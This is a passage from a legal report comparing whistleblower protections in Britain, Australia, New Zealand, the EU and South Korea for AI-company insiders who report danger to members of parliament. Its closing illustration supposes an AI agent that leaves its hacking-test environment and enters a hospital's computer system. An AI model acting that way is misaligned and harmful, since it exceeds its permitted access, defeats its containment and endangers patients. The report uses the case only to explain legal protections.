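The new majority has many other subjects to investigate, including Trump's family businesses. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* names Elon Musk, a former Trump adviser, as a possible target. An engineer at Musk's AI company who reports a dangerous model could therefore have her evidence treated as part of an inquiry into Musk's politics. She has more reason than most insiders to ask for a separate technical interview with Republican staff present.

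## Members of parliament as recipients in Australia, Britain and New Zealand

Australia, Britain and New Zealand each have a general whistleblower law that covers private-sector companies, listed or unlisted. All three laws protect some warnings about danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law. Most American statutes do not protect such warnings.

The three countries differ in whether and when they protect workers who report to a member of parliament (MP). A British worker can go straight to an MP, while an Australian must report to a regulator first. New Zealand does not protect workers who report to an ordinary MP, although they can eventually go to a government minister. British law is the most relevant to AI workers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

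### Britain: any MP, without a prior report

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report to a "prescribed person", which usually means a regulator. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, 2014) lists these recipients and the subjects on which each can take reports. The entry for "a member of the House of Commons" reads "any matter specified in this column", so an MP can receive a report on any subject that the order assigns to any regulator. Members of the Scottish Parliament joined the list in December 2022 on the same terms, but members of the House of Lords are not on it.

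The British government sets out the conditions in *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026). The worker must reasonably believe four things:

- The disclosure is in the public interest.
- It shows a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health and safety, or the concealment of any of these.
- The wrongdoing falls within the recipient's remit.
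- The information and any allegations are substantially true.

The order has no entry for AI, so an AI worker has to fit her report under another subject, such as data protection, online safety, consumer safety, competition or serious fraud. The widest entry, for the local councils that enforce health and safety law, covers matters that may affect the health and safety of "any member of the public" and arise from people's activities at work. Read literally, that includes a model that helps its users make a pathogen, since building the model is work. A tribunal might think the entry was meant for more ordinary accidents, but the worker needs only a reasonable belief that her report fits.

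Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a forecast of danger is harder to protect than a report of an incident. The act covers a danger that is happening or "likely" to happen, and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) an appeal tribunal read "likely", in another part of the same definition, as more probable than not. William Saunders's forecast of a 10 percent or greater chance of catastrophic AI may not meet that standard. A worker with a similar view could reply that the test is whether people are likely to be in danger, not whether they are likely to be harmed, and that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is already a danger.

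MPs have been on the list only since April 2014, after the Conservative MP David Davis presented a bill on the subject. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2014* (2014) called the change "incremental" because the law already protected some disclosures to MPs. But those disclosures had to meet the stricter test that applies to telling a newspaper. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and it must be reasonable to go outside the usual channels. She also needs a further justification, such as an earlier report, a fear of retaliation or an exceptionally serious failure. A worker who goes to an MP about a listed subject no longer has to prove any of this. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, makes the same point about members of the Scottish Parliament and adds that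 their status makes it easier to bring a claim against the employer.

The 1996 act also voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a London engineer from taking a qualifying report to her MP.

#### What MPs do with reports

*Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies* (2025), the government's list for workers, says they can go to "your MP". The order itself covers every member of the House of Commons, so an engineer could write to the chair of the science committee instead. By convention, though, MPs leave individual cases to the constituency's own member, so the chair's office might refer her to her own MP.

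The 2026 guidance is for prescribed persons generally, and most of it suits regulators better than MPs, who cannot inspect companies. It advises prescribed persons to take any concern about wrongdoing seriously, and notes that only a tribunal can decide whether a complaint legally counts as whistleblowing. In a November 2022 debate, a minister described the MP's role as helping constituents reach a regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2022 Debate* (2022). Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so the MP would have to choose which of several bodies to approach.

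Labour MP Meg Hillier told the minister that many of her colleagues probably did not know they were prescribed persons, and that their staff would struggle to recognise a true whistleblower (Parallel Parliament).

Queensland has more specific rules for its state legislators. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Information for Members of Parliament, their role as a 'proper authority'* explains that the state's law on disclosures about public bodies forbids an MP from referring a report to another body if that would create an unacceptable risk of reprisal. The state parliament's rules also guide members on protecting a source's identity.

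Official reports do not show how often British workers make disclosures to MPs. Most prescribed persons must publish the number of disclosures they receive each year, but MPs are exempt. In 2022 the minister said this was because MPs have no regulatory function. The reports therefore would not show whether AI workers go to MPs either.

#### Keeping the source's name secret

An MP may not be able to keep a promise of confidentiality. Protect's *Speaking Up with confidence* describes the case of Johnny Mercer, a minister and former soldier who said that several people had told him about alleged murders by British special forces in Afghanistan. A public inquiry demanded their names, and its chair threatened Mercer with prison when he refused. The inquiry had a reasonable argument for hearing from the sources directly, since it could offer them confidentiality and protection from prosecution,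 but they had confided in Mercer without agreeing to speak to an inquiry. An AI insider who doesn't want her name passed on should ask the MP what they would do if a court or inquiry demanded it.

### Australia: a regulator first

Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* covers current and former company officers, employees and suppliers who report misconduct, an "improper state of affairs", or conduct that represents "a danger to the public or the financial system". The Whistleblowing Service's *Whistleblower rights and protections* quotes these phrases from the law. Section 1317AAD adds two ways to make a disclosure to a legislator or journalist. The legislator can be a member of the federal parliament or of any state or territory parliament.

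Each route requires an earlier report of the same information. Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019* requires that report to go to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies; the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers; or another federal authority designated by the government. An employee who warns only her manager is protected for that warning, but it does not count as the earlier report she needs before going to an MP.

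#### The public-interest route

For a "public interest disclosure", the employee must then:

1. wait at least 90 days after the report to the regulator;
2. have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting, or has acted, on the matter;
3. have reasonable grounds to believe that a further disclosure would be in the public interest;
4. after the 90 days, give the regulator written notice that identifies the earlier report and states that she intends to make a public interest disclosure;
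5. tell the MP or journalist no more than is necessary to inform them of the wrongdoing.

The second condition could stop her even if the regulator is doing very little, because the section refers to action "to address the matters" and does not require the action to be adequate. If ASIC writes back that it has opened an inquiry, she probably has to keep waiting, however slow the inquiry seems. If ASIC tells her nothing, she can more easily show that she had no reason to think anyone was acting.

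#### The emergency route

An "emergency disclosure" has no waiting period. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns "a substantial and imminent danger" to people's health or safety or to the natural environment. She must still make the earlier report and give the written notice, and she can disclose only what is necessary to inform the MP of the danger. The section sets no minimum time between these steps, so she could in principle complete them all in a day.

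"Imminent" is narrower than the American standard of a "substantial and specific danger". It could cover a fault in a system hospitals now use, but probably not a model that might become uncontrollable after another year of training.

If an employee meets the conditions, her employer cannot discipline her or enforce a contract against her because of the disclosure, and she can seek compensation or her job back.

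Requiring insiders to report to the regulator first makes sense where the regulator can fix the problem, because the company's secrets stay with officials and the MP hears only about problems the regulator has failed to fix. But ASIC's expertise is in companies and markets, so it may not know how to handle a report about a dangerous model. An AI company can also release a new model well within the 90-day waiting period.

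### New Zealand: ordinary MPs excluded

New Zealand's *Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022* covers former employees, contractors, board members and volunteers, among others, so a director in Helen Toner's position at OpenAI would qualify. Under the Act, "serious wrongdoing" includes a serious risk to public health or public safety, even if no law has been broken.

The discloser can report to her own organisation or to an "appropriate authority". The act defines that term broadly enough to include the head of any public-sector body, but section 25 expressly excludes ministers and members of parliament.

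Neither the act nor the Office of the Ombudsman's *Guidance for Ministers* (2025) explains the exclusion, which was also in the previous act, from 2000. One plausible reason is that an MP has no power to investigate a company. The act's treatment of ministers fits that explanation. They have more power to get something done, and a discloser can go to one if she reasonably believes that the first recipient handled her report badly or did not deal with the wrongdoing.

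This second step is easier to reach than Australia's. The employee does not have to wait 90 days, and she can go to a minister even if the first recipient took some action, provided she reasonably believes the action did not address the wrongdoing. Under the act, a recipient should deal with a report within 20 working days, though she cannot enforce that in court. The minister can refer the matter to an authority or commission an independent investigator.

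The drawback of this design is that a protected report never reaches the opposition. An employee who thinks the government is too close to an AI company can make a protected complaint about the government's inaction only to a member of that government. In the United States, by contrast, several of the laws that name Congress protect disclosures to members of either party.

A discloser can still ask an MP for advice. The act preserves her protection if she also tells another person in confidence to get advice on whether or how to make a protected disclosure. The Office of the Ombudsman confirms that this person can be a minister, and the act's wording does not exclude an ordinary MP. But she can only seek advice on whether or how to disclose, and asking the MP to raise the matter in parliament would go beyond that.

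The act overrides contracts and gives the discloser immunity from civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings for making a protected disclosure. A company therefore could not do to her what Meta did to Sarah Wynn-Williams, as long as she made the disclosure to the right recipient.

### The European Union and South Korea

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for member states. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, data protection and network security, so it may not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It also extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

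eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* describes three protected routes under the EU directive: reporting inside the organisation, reporting to a competent authority, and public disclosure. The directive does not make legislators a separate category of recipient, but its preamble mentions elected officials, alongside the media, as a channel for making information public. Public disclosure has conditions much like Australia's. In general, the worker must have reported to an authority that failed to act in time, usually within three months, or have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent danger or that an authority would not deal with the breach. A private email to one legislator also may not count as "public" disclosure, so an AI worker would be safer reporting to the authority.

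South Korea's approach is closer to Britain's. The decree implementing its Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act names members of the National Assembly among the recipients. But the act covers only breaches of several hundred listed laws, so a worker has to identify which of them the conduct breaches before she writes to a member.

### How parliamentary privilege differs from employment protection

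Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689 separately protects witnesses before parliamentary committees. It forbids courts to question "proceedings in Parliament", and Australia and New Zealand inherited the rule. A witness's evidence is part of those proceedings, so a company cannot sue her over it for defamation or for breaking a promise of secrecy. American law gives less protection to a witness who testifies without a subpoena, because the company may still have a contract claim against her.

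Privilege does not by itself give a dismissed witness her job back, but other rules deal with reprisals. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it an offence to penalise someone for evidence given to the federal parliament or its committees. In Britain, an 1892 act on witnesses at public inquiries does the same for evidence given to parliamentary committees, and lets the court that convicts an employer award the witness compensation for lost work. New Zealand's parliament can treat such a reprisal as contempt. It is much less clear that American criminal law forbids a company to fire a witness after she has testified to Congress.

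Parliamentary privilege usually does not cover an email to an MP. In 1958 the House of Commons voted by 218 to 213 that even an MP's letter to a minister about a constituent's complaint was not a proceeding in Parliament. The Australian act is wider because it includes documents prepared for the business of a parliamentary committee.

That wider scope can hurt the whistleblower. vLex's *BDR21 v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* summarises a case in which a person sued under the whistleblower law for federal public bodies and relied partly on matters connected with proceedings in Parliament. A judge struck out parts of the claim, and an appeal failed. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia also considered whether privilege prevented a claimant from proving disclosures linked to a committee. An AI company's employee could face the same difficulty under the Corporations Act, because the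 rule that stops her employer from suing over her evidence might also stop her from using that evidence to prove why she lost her job. Her earlier report to ASIC would help, because it is not a parliamentary document.

### One email in three countries

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves its test environment and enters a hospital's computer system, where it could have altered patients' prescriptions. The company shuts the agent down and tells nobody. A tester who saw the logs emails a legislator, and the company fires her for it.

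**In Britain**, the email to an MP probably counts as a protected disclosure. The tester can reasonably believe that the incident endangered patients and breached data protection law, and both subjects are on the list. She can claim in an employment tribunal, which can award uncapped compensation. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal and has a strong enough case, the tribunal can order the company to keep paying her until the hearing.

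In Australia, section 1317AAD does not protect the same email because she had not first reported to a regulator, which here should have been ASIC. After reporting to ASIC, she might have been able to use the emergency route the same day if the weakness that let the agent out was still open and other agents were running. If the company had already fixed the weakness, the danger was probably no longer imminent, and she would have had to wait 90 days. In either case, the MP would need to know about the hospital and the company's silence, but not how the agent got in.

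In New Zealand, an AI company insider who emails an MP to report an incident has no protection. She might have some if she writes in confidence to ask how to report it. She could instead send the full account to the head of the public body responsible for workplace safety or privacy and, if that body handles it badly, go to a minister.

| | Britain | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday's email** | Probably protected | Not protected | Not protected, unless she was asking for confidential advice |
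| **Earliest protected report to a legislator** | Immediately | After a report to a regulator and written notice, with a 90-day wait unless the danger is imminent | After a first recipient has failed to deal with the matter properly |
| **Which legislators** | Members of the House of Commons and the Scottish Parliament | Members of any federal, state or territory parliament | Ministers only |
| **Limit on detail** | None specific to MPs | No more than is necessary | None specific to ministers, except for security, defence and diplomatic information |
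| **Secrecy agreements** | Void if they would prevent a protected disclosure | The company cannot enforce them over a protected disclosure | No effect on a protected disclosure |
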